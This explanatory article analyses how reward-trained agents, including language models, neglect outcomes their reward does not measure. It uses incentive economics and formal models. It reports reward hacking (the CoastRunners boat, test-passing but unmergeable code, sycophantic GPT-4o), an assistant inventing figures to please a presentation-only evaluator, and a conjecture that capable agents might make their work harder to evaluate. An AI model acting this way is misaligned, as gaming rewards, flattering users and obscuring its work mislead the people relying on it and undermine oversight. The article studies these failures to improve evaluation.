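# How Reward-Trained Agents Respond When Outcomes Are Hard to Observe

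## What does it mean to train an agent on outcomes that are hard to observe?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program, called the agent, tries an action, receives a score, and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers of large language models now use at least one stage of this training after the models have learned to predict text. Whoever assigns the scores can base them only on what they or their instruments can observe. Someone scoring a summary, for example, can see its length at a glance but may need an afternoon to check whether every claim in it is true.

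The true objective is what the designer wants from the agent, including whatever nobody measures. The proxy reward is the number that training uses instead. One practical reason to use a proxy is that people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

### Policy, reward and return

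A policy is the agent's rule for acting. For each situation it assigns a probability to each possible action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the temperature of the room, and the actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target, and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random; over many trials it settles on heating the room when the room is cold. (Even this reward leaves something out, since it takes no account of the fuel bill.)

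The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. For a chatbot, the run is often a single step in which the prompt is the situation, the whole answer is the action, and the one reward for that answer is the entire return.

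The best-known case of a proxy reward that failed to capture the aim of a task comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who ran the experiment, had assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its proxy reward while moving away from the true objective. Finishing a race is easy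 to observe, but it was not part of the score. With language models, the outcome missing from the reward is often also hard to observe.

### Where a language model's reward comes from

The longest-established source is human comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Nobody can read every answer that training produces, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *s*(*x*, *y*), fitted so that

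$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, people would be expected to prefer each one half the time. If one leads by 2, they would be expected to prefer it about 88 per cent of the time. The fitting uses only which answer people preferred, not their reasons, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, an authoritative tone or certain formatting can earn a high score if it regularly accompanied approval.

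Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the answer. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. The checking program, or verifier, extracts the final answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model arrived at it. For code, the verifier runs unit tests, which compare what the code does with known correct results.

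Many tasks have no single right answer to check. For medical and scientific questions, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every prompt its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model acts as judge and decides whether the answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j r_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j r_j}$$

where *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it does not, and *r<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of that criterion. They set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. An answer that met one essential and one optional criterion and missed an important one would therefore earn 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. With correctness as the only criterion, the formula reduces to the verifier's 1 or 0. Fixed weights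 turned out to be somewhat brittle. The trained models did better overall when the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating, although nobody can then read off how much each criterion counted.

Whatever the source of the reward, the standard objective has the same form:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

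The first term is the average proxy reward *R* over prompts *x* from a training set *D* and answers *y* from the policy π. The second is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for behaving differently from a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, normally the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the agent closer to its starting point and leaves it less free to pursue reward. The penalty limits how far an agent can exploit a flaw in *R* but doesn't fix the flaw. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models, which rely heavily on verifiers, drop the penalty so that the model can explore more widely.

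### Five ways an outcome can be hard to observe

An outcome dimension is one way a result can be better or worse, such as in correctness, length or cost. Rewards fail to capture dimensions for different reasons.

Some outcomes are never recorded. A call centre, for example, logs the length of each call but never finds out whether the caller's problem stayed solved. Automated tests for code also miss some outcomes. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025, most of which had passed the tests of a widely used benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes, even after an adjustment for inconsistency among the reviewers. Some changes did not properly fix the problem, and others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions,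 neither of which the tests measure.

Other outcomes are recorded with noise, like weight on a bathroom scale that reads a kilo high one morning and a kilo low the next. Expert judgement is noisy too. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test built from professional tasks, specialists ranked unlabelled pieces of work against each other. They agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 per cent. METR's maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes that had already gone into their projects. Noise may do limited harm as long as the record still tends to favour better outcomes. The experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) fit a prediction that such noise mainly affects the speed of learning.

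Outcomes can also be hard to observe because they come late. A roof repaired in June may not leak until November. A coding agent's change can pass every test today and still make the software harder to extend a year from now, long after the end of the training run that could have used that information. By then many other changes have gone in, and someone has to work out which of them caused the trouble. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

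Some outcomes are left out of the reward because recording them would take too much money or time. A carmaker tests how well a car protects its passengers by wrecking it, so it crashes only a few. In *GDPval*, each expert comparison took more than an hour on average. By Lambert's account, the reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, was trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts. At an hour per prompt, that would be about 16 years of full-time work. The usual solution is to measure only the part that takes little money or time. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a city that cannot afford to monitor traffic speed on every road. It monitors the highways, and congestion moves to the local streets.

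Finally, the evaluator, meaning the person or model whose judgement supplies the reward, may see the outcome clearly and still misjudge it. For example, patients can mistake a doctor's warm manner for skill. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI said it believed the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had held sycophancy in check. Unlike random noise, errors from misperception lean in one direction, so averaging over many ratings does not remove them.

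A single outcome can be hard to observe in several of these ways. For example, tests don't measure the quality of code, judging it takes a skilled reviewer's time, and it becomes fully clear only after months.

### Value weight, reward weight and behavioural weight

Suppose that a result scores *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on along its outcome dimensions. The value weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is how much dimension *i* counts in the true objective, and the reward weight *r<sub>i</sub>* is how much it counts in the proxy reward. In the simplest case both are weighted sums:

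$$V=\sum_i w_i x_i \qquad\qquad R=\sum_i r_i x_i$$

Only the proportions between reward weights matter, since doubling every weight doesn't change how answers rank. A dimension that the reward leaves out has a weight of zero. A rubric with fixed weights lists them, but a reward model's weights have to be inferred from how its score changes when an answer changes.

Some mismatches are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and bedroom, a set of rooms that earns more reward is never worth less to the owner. If it counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms earns 0, even though the owner values the second result twice as much. Pan and colleagues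 call a milder mismatch "misweighting", in which the reward includes everything that matters but gets the relative importance wrong.

The behavioural weight *b<sub>i</sub>* is how much a dimension counts in the trained agent's choices. Measuring it requires offering the agent trade-offs and seeing what it picks. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping agents this way in a mock online store. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomised the positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "Sponsored". They then fitted a statistical model that estimates a coefficient for each attribute's effect on the odds of a purchase. These coefficients serve as behavioural weights. A place in the top row, which is worth nothing to the buyer, multiplied the odds by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and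 by about 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Explicitly telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect.

Reward distortion is a shift in the agent's behaviour away from the true objective, caused by a mismatch between value weights and reward weights. Demonstrating it requires showing that *b* differs from *w* and that *r* caused the difference. The shopping experiment shows only that *b* differs from *w*, because nobody outside the companies knows how their rewards weighted position on a page, or whether they included it at all. If *r* agrees with *w* but the agent's choices still differ from both, the problem comes from the learning rather than the reward.

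### From evaluator to agent

The links between these weights form a chain, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, laid out for RLHF: a user judges behaviour, a reward model learns from the judgements, and an agent learns from the reward model. In general terms:

evaluator's judgement → reward → trained agent

Leike and colleagues stressed that one can ask separately whether the reward model matches the user's intentions and whether the agent's policy does. This helps locate the source of an error, because a dimension can be overweighted at any stage, including the first, when users reward flattery. The dimensions most likely to be overweighted are salient ones, which draw an evaluator's attention or are easy for a learner to pick up, whatever their value.

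A reward model can also introduce errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models with people on pairs of answers in which one version has an added feature, such as vagueness or jargon. The models' rate of preference differed from the human rate by more than 50 per cent for vagueness and jargon, but by only about 15 per cent for structured formatting. The agent can add a further error if it comes to rely on an easy feature more than the reward warrants. When a program checks the answers instead, no person judges each one, but someone has still decided beforehand what the program should check. An overlong answer looks the same whether the evaluators, the reward model or the agent caused the problem, but retraining the reward model will not help if the evaluators themselves prefer length.

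### An assistant with one unit of effort

A small example puts numbers on the trade-off. An assistant has one unit of effort to divide between presentation, which the evaluator sees, and accuracy, which the evaluator does not see. Each has a value weight of 1, and each yields the square root of the effort spent on it. The first quarter-unit of effort on accuracy therefore yields 0.5, and the next quarter-unit only another 0.21. If *p* is the share that goes to presentation, the total value is

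$$V(p)=\sqrt{p}+\sqrt{1-p}$$

Squaring both sides gives *V*² = 1 + 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when *p* is one half. The even split is therefore best, with a total value of 2√½, or about 1.41. Small departures from it reduce the total only slightly; a 60 to 40 split lowers it by half of one per cent. At 90 to 10 in favour of presentation the total falls to 1.26, and with all the effort on one side it is 1.

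An evaluator who sees only the presentation gives the even split 0.71 and the 90-to-10 split 0.95, so the worse work earns the higher reward. Economists have studied the same problem in paying employees whose work is only partly visible, and their multitask theory of incentives predicts how far effort will shift toward the visible part.

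## What does the economics of incentives predict?

Employers can usually count what a worker produces more easily than they can judge how good it is, and pay tied to the count draws effort away from quality. The standard economic model of this problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They wanted to explain why many employment contracts specify a fixed wage. Earlier theory, which gave each worker a single task, implied that pay should depend on performance wherever an employer could measure it. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that most jobs contain several tasks, so paying for one changes how much effort goes into the others.

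### Pay for work that is measured with error

In the model, a worker (the agent) chooses an amount of effort *e<sub>i</sub>* for each task *i*. Effort is costly to the worker, and each further unit costs more than the last. The employer (the principal) benefits from the effort but cannot see it. What the employer sees is a signal for each task, equal to the effort plus a random error with variance σ<sub>i</sub>². The variance is small for the number of shirts a machinist sews and larger for how well the shirts will wear. For a task that nobody can measure, it is infinite. Pay consists of a fixed sum *s* and a rate *r<sub>i</sub>* for each unit of signal:

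$$\text{pay}=s+\sum_i r_i\,(e_i+\varepsilon_i)$$

The pay rate corresponds to the reward weight of a trained agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in earlier work that linear pay is the efficient contract if the worker adjusts effort continuously and can watch the results build up, so it is not just a mathematical convenience.

The worker is also risk-averse, and so prefers a certain $100 to a gamble that pays $100 on average. A noisy signal makes part of the pay a gamble, so the employer has to compensate the worker for the risk. For one task, this compensation is ½ρ*r*²σ², where ρ measures how strongly the worker dislikes risk. The best contract maximises the joint gain, which is the value of the work minus the costs of effort and risk.

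With one task, the best pay rate takes two steps to find. Suppose that effort *e* is worth *we* to the employer and costs the worker ½*ce*². The worker adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it pays, which happens at *e* = *r*/*c*. Substituting this into the joint gain and choosing the best *r* gives, for each task,

$$r_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\rho\,c_i\,\sigma_i^2}$$

The numerator is the value weight, which is how much a little more effort on the task is worth. If the measure is exact or the worker doesn't mind risk, the denominator is 1 and the pay rate equals the value weight. More noise or more dislike of risk lowers the rate. A high *c*, which means that effort quickly becomes harder to supply, also lowers it, because a bonus then produces little extra work while still exposing the worker to risk. With *w* and *c* both equal to 1, the best rate is 1 for an exact measure, 0.5 when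 ρσ² is 1, and 0.25 when it is 3.

### The teacher and the test

This formula sets each rate separately, which is correct only if effort on one task does not make effort on another more costly. A teacher's day doesn't work like that. Holmstrom and Milgrom took up a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. (In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography classes answers to the state's tests of basic skills.)

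Let task 1 be teaching the tested skills and task 2 teaching higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The teacher does some of task 2 without extra pay. The best rate for test results is then

$$r_1=\frac{w_1-w_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1+\rho\,\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11}-\dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

*C*<sub>12</sub> is how much a unit of effort on tested skills raises the cost of the next unit of effort on thinking skills. *C*<sub>11</sub> and *C*<sub>22</sub> are how fast each task becomes more costly as the teacher does more of it. For each extra unit of tested teaching, the teacher gives up *C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub> units of untested teaching. The formula's numerator is therefore the value of drawing out more effort on the test, minus what the pupils lose elsewhere. The denominator again adjusts for risk.

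Suppose both kinds of teaching have a value weight of 1, *C*<sub>11</sub> and *C*<sub>22</sub> are 1, and *C*<sub>12</sub> is 0.5. Even with a perfectly accurate test, the best rate is 0.5, half of what the one-task formula gives. If thinking skills are worth twice as much as tested skills, the best rate is zero, and if they are worth more, it is negative. If teaching fractions well instead makes reasoning easier to teach, *C*<sub>12</sub> is negative, and the school should pay more for test results than it would for the tested skills alone.

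Flat pay is the best contract when a worker has a single supply of attention and can move it freely between tasks. Any bonus on a measured task then draws all the attention to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy, care over details or helpful advice, and they assume the job is worth nothing without these. A bonus for punctuality leaves no attention for the unmeasured qualities, while a penalty for punctuality leaves none for finishing on time. A builder on a fixed fee still does some work willingly and, having no reason to prefer one division of it over another, can follow the owner's wishes. The result holds even if the builder does not mind risk. But it depends heavily on the assumption that the unmeasured qualities are essential. If a careless but punctual renovation kept most of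 its value, a bonus might still be worth paying.

Employers can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, and offer strong incentives only to the first. Consistent with this theory, studies of electronics companies found that the difficulty of measuring individual salespeople's results was the best predictor of whether a company used its own employees, who typically face weaker incentives, or independent agents.

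### A measure that responds to the wrong actions

Pay can distort behaviour even when there is no noise in the performance measure. In a 1992 paper, the economist George Baker considered a measure that responds to the worker's actions in different proportions than true value does. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield retell a later example from Baker and colleagues about a garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair. Repairs are easy to count, but a mechanic can complete more of them by persuading customers to pay for work their cars don't need.

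With two actions, A and B, geometry gives the size of the problem. Let the vector **m** hold the amounts by which each action raises the measure, and **v** the amounts by which each raises true value. If both actions are equally costly and risk is negligible, the best pay rate is

$$r=\frac{\lVert \mathbf v\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf m\rVert}\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the vectors. The ratio of lengths only converts the units of the measure into units of value. The cosine is 1 when the measure and true value favour the same mix of actions, and it falls to 0 at a right angle, where paying for the measure produces effort but no value on balance.

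*Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts* (Nuño-Ledesma, 2025) reports a laboratory test of these predictions with 88 students. (The details here come from a 2020 draft.) Each student played a worker for 32 rounds, choosing a whole number from 0 to 60 as the effort for each of two activities. The higher the number, the more points the student lost. A computer played the employer, which removed any motive to be fair or generous. Half the students faced mild misalignment, with an angle of 17 degrees, and half faced severe misalignment, at 71 degrees. In the severe condition, each unit of activity A added 10 points to the measure and 8 to quality, while each unit of activity B added 2 to the measure and 58 to quality.

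Everyone played 16 rounds at the pay rate the theory recommends for their condition and 16 at the rate it recommends for the other condition. The rate was therefore too low in half the rounds under mild misalignment and too high in half the rounds under severe misalignment.

| Misalignment | Pay rate | Effort on A, predicted | Effort on A, observed | Effort on B, predicted | Effort on B, observed |
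|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5.47 (recommended) | 16.4 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 20.7 |
| Mild | 1.88 (too low) | 5.7 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Severe | 1.88 (recommended) | 18.8 | 19.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Severe | 5.47 (too high) | 54.7 | 50.2 | 10.9 | 13.3 |

The students followed the measure closely. Under severe misalignment, they put most of their effort into activity A at both pay rates, although B did far more for quality. Raising the rate in this case increased both kinds of effort and improved quality, but the extra effort cost more than the extra quality was worth, and the employer's profit fell by about 430 points a round. Under mild misalignment, the low rate reduced profit by only 89 points, a little over half the predicted loss. An employer who is unsure how good a measure is might therefore do better with the lower pay rate, at least with costs like these.

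The students had an on-screen calculator that showed the earnings from any choice, so the experiment tests whether people respond to incentives they can work out, not how they behave in an ordinary job. The experiment also set no limit on total effort, so students could do more of A without doing less of B. In a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories, a bonus for each unit produced raised quantity at the expense of quality (abstract in Organizations and Markets, *Field Experiment in Multitasking*, 2013).

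People also respond to goodwill, which the computerised employer ruled out. In an experiment in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi‐task Principal–Agent Model* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2004), employers could offer either a rate for the one task that a contract could cover or a voluntary bonus to be decided later. Almost all workers paid by the rate neglected the other task. Those promised a bonus worked hard on both, and many employers did reward them.

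Withholding a measure from the employer can help too, though the evidence is mixed. In Dadon and Zultan's *Missing the forest for the trees* (2023), students added up numbers for managers, who chose the students' bonuses after seeing a noisy signal of how many answers were correct. In one version, the signal also tended to rise with the total number of answers, right or wrong. Productivity rose when the experimenters removed the total's effect on the signal partway through. When they introduced that effect partway through, students submitted more answers but did not become less productive.

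### What carries over to a trained agent

Three parts of the economic model do not apply to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent has no wage, and doubling its reward costs the developer nothing, although doing so weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. The usual training objective also does not penalise effort. It maximises average reward, so it includes no ordinary risk aversion either. An agent that always earns 0.5 does as well as one that earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half.

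Without risk aversion, ρ is zero and the denominators in both pay formulas become 1. Random error in a measure is then no reason to lower that measure's reward weight, though it can still slow learning. The numerator in the teacher's formula stays the same because it depends on what the teacher gives up, not on risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their analysis doesn't require a risk-averse agent. The part of the theory that still applies to trained agents is about competition between measured and unmeasured work.

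That competition exists only if something is scarce. A coding agent with a limit of 100 steps that uses 80 to get tests to pass has 20 left for making the code readable. An answer with a maximum length has less room for evidence if it opens with a long summary. Computing time is also limited, and so is the model's capacity, since training that improves one skill can weaken another. But these limits do not always force a trade-off between outcomes. More reasoning before an answer may improve both its accuracy and its coherence, just as the fractions lesson also teaches reasoning.

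Flat pay is harder to apply to model training. It works for the builder because people do some work willingly and will follow instructions about how to divide it. A constant reward does not favor any answer over another, so training leaves the model as it was. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the model behaved before this stage of training.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the economic lesson applies to AI. They compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, which does not specify what should happen in every situation. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot verify some facts. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, because rewards have similar gaps for similar reasons. Even a job that looks like one task may contain several. Fetching coffee, for example,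 includes not hurting anyone on the way. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for making a fast trip without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward the car for making room for other drivers. A weaker reward for fast trips may therefore produce better driving overall.

They also point out that law, custom and reputation fill gaps in human contracts but not in reward functions. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room and does not mention a vase in the way. The worker will still walk around the vase, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. The contrast is less sharp for today's language models, which learn a good deal about such customs from text before reward training begins. But reward training can weaken what they learned if ignoring a custom saves time.

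Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of that paper, also presents a more hopeful possibility in Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). Firms spend money on supervising people because most people dislike work. AI agents have reward functions that can "ostensibly be designed to prevent shirking", which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary. If so, firms made up of AI agents could grow much larger than firms made up of people. But Hadfield and Koh caution that reward functions, like contracts, are incomplete, and that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is really optimising.

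The two positions are compatible if shirking means doing too little work in total. An agent with no distaste for effort may use every step it has and still work on the wrong things. The assistant that divides one unit of effort between presentation and accuracy never shirks in this sense. But if it maximizes only a reward for presentation, it puts the whole unit into presentation, and the value of its work falls from 1.41 to 1, a loss of 29 per cent.

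### A model of reward hacking

Few trained agents ignore the true objective as completely as that. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to agents whose behaviour follows the reward only in part. A share λ of the agent's motivation comes from the reward, and the remaining 1 − λ comes from the true objective, which the agent has absorbed in some other way. The behavioural weight of each outcome dimension is then

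$$b_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the reward covers dimension } i\\[2pt] (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

The agent has a fixed budget of effort, and effort on each dimension has diminishing returns. It divides the budget to maximise the sum of its results, each multiplied by its behavioural weight. The agent need not calculate any of this, as long as its choices look as if it did. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

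Suppose that λ is 0.8 for the assistant and that the reward gives presentation a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0. The behavioural weights are then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 for presentation and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for accuracy. When returns follow a square root, effort divides in proportion to the squares of these weights, here 1 to 0.04, so presentation gets about 0.96 of the effort and accuracy about 0.04. The value of the work is √0.96 + √0.04, or about 1.18, which is 17 per cent below the best possible.

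The main theorem is that every dimension outside the reward gets less effort than it should, as long as λ is above zero and the reward gives positive weight to the dimensions it covers. The proof compares each behavioural weight with the corresponding value weight. Wang and Huang call this ratio the distortion index:

$$D_i=\frac{b_i}{w_i}$$

The index is 1 − λ for every uncovered dimension and higher for every covered one. Every uncovered dimension therefore receives less than its proper share of effort, because otherwise every covered dimension would receive more than its proper share and the total would exceed the budget. The argument is sound, and it does not depend on how the developer trained the agent.

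The model's assumptions limit where it applies. It assumes that effort on one dimension cannot improve another, although Wang and Huang acknowledge that such spillovers would reduce the distortion. It also assumes that whatever the reward doesn't control matches the true objective exactly. But a language model may have biases before reward training begins. If it already puts too much weight on accuracy, a reward for presentation could bring it closer to the right balance.

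Wang and Huang also propose that developers use the index to find an agent's weaknesses before releasing it. They would list the relevant outcome dimensions, ask experts or users for the value weights, and measure the reward weights by changing answers and seeing how the score changes. They would then monitor the dimensions with the most extreme indices, though this method would miss any dimension that nobody listed. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) similarly finds that employers of human workers should spend more on assessing the tasks a worker is more inclined to shirk.

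### Two claims that go too far

According to a corollary of the theorem, a covered dimension gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its value weight. The case of the assistant is a counterexample. If the reward weight on presentation is cut from 1 to 0.5, half its value weight, the behavioural weights become 0.6 for presentation and 0.2 for accuracy. Effort is split in proportion to their squares, 0.36 and 0.04, so presentation still gets 0.9 of the effort when it should get 0.5. Its index is 0.6, below 1 but three times the index for accuracy.

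A reward weight above the value weight doesn't always bring too much effort either. With λ still at 0.8, three dimensions with value weights of 1 and reward weights of 2, 10 and 0 have behavioural weights of 1.8, 8.2 and 0.2. The first dimension's reward weight is twice its value weight, yet it gets under 5 per cent of the effort instead of a third, because almost all the effort goes to the second.

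Both claims compare a dimension's index with 1, when effort depends on how the index compares with those of the other dimensions. With square-root returns, a dimension gets too much effort exactly when

$$D_i^2>\sum_j e_j^{\ast}D_j^2$$

where *e<sub>j</sub>*<sup>∗</sup> is the share of effort that dimension *j* ought to get. Wang and Huang use a comparison of this kind in their own example of sycophancy, where the reward overvalues users' satisfaction relative to accuracy. For a developer, the practical consequence is that cutting the weight on an overdone dimension may reduce the distortion without ending it. Here the loss falls from 17 to 11 per cent.

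The other doubtful claim concerns agents that use tools such as a browser, a calendar or a payment system. Each tool adds at least one thing that can go well or badly, and so does each pair of tools that must work together. If a fraction *a* of the pairs interact, an agent with *T* tools has at least

$$N(T)=T+a\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

outcome dimensions. If one pair in five interacts, 10 tools produce 19 dimensions and 100 tools produce 1,090. A developer who can afford one check per tool would cover 53 per cent of them in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. As long as spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the covered share approaches zero. This part of the argument follows from the assumptions.

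Wang and Huang then conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit. That step requires the loss to grow as the share of dimensions that the reward covers shrinks, which their theorem does not establish. For example, if the reward covers just one dimension, all dimensions have equal value, and λ stays at 0.8, the loss is 17 per cent with 2 dimensions, peaks at about 25 per cent with 6, and falls to about 1 per cent with 1,000. The loss is small with 1,000 dimensions because, although the covered dimension gets 2.4 per cent of the effort when it should get 0.1 per cent, the other 999 share the rest evenly, as they should.

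This does not make agents with many tools safe. If the reward drives 99 per cent of behaviour instead of 80, the loss peaks at 101 dimensions and reaches 80 per cent. The calculation also adds up the value of each result, so success on one can make up for failure on another. But if an agent books a flight for the wrong date, a well-chosen hotel does not make up for it. When every step is essential, neglecting a single dimension can ruin the whole result, as it does for the builder.

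One objection to the tool-count argument is that a single evaluator could judge the agent's whole performance without a separate check for every interaction. Wang and Huang reply that a single score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator. But a single number can reflect many outcomes. If the assistant's reward were the sum of its results for presentation and accuracy, it would still be one number, and maximising it would produce the even split. The difficulty is building an evaluator that observes all the outcomes and weights them correctly.

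The paper's most speculative idea is that a sufficiently capable agent would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Greater capability would benefit the agent's users up to some threshold, but just beyond it they might be worse off. Wang and Huang present this as a conjecture and leave part of the mathematics unproved.

They report no experiments but suggest giving the same model more and more tools and checking whether its work gets worse on dimensions that nobody evaluates. The comparison would need care because a fixed budget spread over more dimensions leaves less for each, even when the reward is perfect. A second group of agents, rewarded on every dimension, would show how much of any decline came from the incomplete reward.

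## What happens to outcomes left out of the reward?

An agent that responds only to its reward will sacrifice an outcome the reward leaves out whenever doing so frees resources to earn more reward. The agent in Wang and Huang's model also gives the true objective some weight apart from the reward. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied how bad the results can get when an agent gives the true objective no such weight.

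### A world with limited resources

Their model describes the world by *L* numbers, one for each outcome dimension the designer cares about. The true objective *V* rises with every one of them. A resource limit rules out some combinations:

$$C(x_1,\dots,x_L)\le 0$$

*C* also rises with every dimension, so once the resources run out, one dimension can improve only if another gets worse. Each dimension has a minimum value.

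The designer can include only *J* of the *L* dimensions in the proxy reward. The agent starts from the current state of the world and keeps changing it until the proxy reward is as high as possible. The results don't depend on how the agent does this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content online. Its outcomes are measured on four dimensions: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true objective is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. The best possible state has 5 on each dimension, for a total of 20. The reward is highest with about 7.1 on each rewarded dimension and 0 on the other two, for a total of 14.1.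 If the system starts with high diversity and well-being, the true total first rises as the system optimizes its reward, then levels off and falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two dimensions the designers choose.

The assistant that divides its effort between presentation and accuracy faces the same kind of limit, since the squares of its two results add up to 1. Rewarding presentation alone lowers the sum of the two results from 1.41 to 1, the same proportional loss as the recommender's.

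### How far a neglected outcome can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every dimension omitted from the reward is at its floor. To see why, suppose the assistant has settled on a state in which accuracy is still above its floor. Lowering accuracy slightly would free some effort, and putting that effort into presentation would raise the reward, so the state is not final. The assistant would give up a lot of accuracy for a tiny improvement in presentation, because accuracy doesn't count towards the reward.

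Reaching the floor need not be a disaster. If the lowest possible accuracy is zero, the assistant's work is still worth 1. But accuracy can also be negative. An answer with no facts in it is merely unhelpful, while one with invented figures can lead a reader into a bad decision. Inventing figures can also save effort, since the writer can pick numbers that suit the chart. Suppose that each point of accuracy below zero frees one more unit of effort for presentation:

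| Lowest possible accuracy | Effort on presentation | Presentation (the reward) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| −8 | 9 | 3 | −5 |
| −99 | 100 | 10 | −89 |

An evaluator who sees only presentation would prefer each row to the one above it.

The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of value *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* must be compact, which here means that no dimension can run off to infinity within it. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. If and only if this condition holds, then for every incomplete proxy reward and every *u*, however low, a low enough floor under an omitted dimension guarantees that optimisation will end up below *u*.

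The proof extends the earlier argument. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy reward among those worth at least *u*. From that state, the agent can lower the omitted dimension a little further and use the freed resources on a rewarded one. This raises the proxy reward above that of every state worth at least *u*, so an agent that maximises the reward must end up in a state worth less than *u*.

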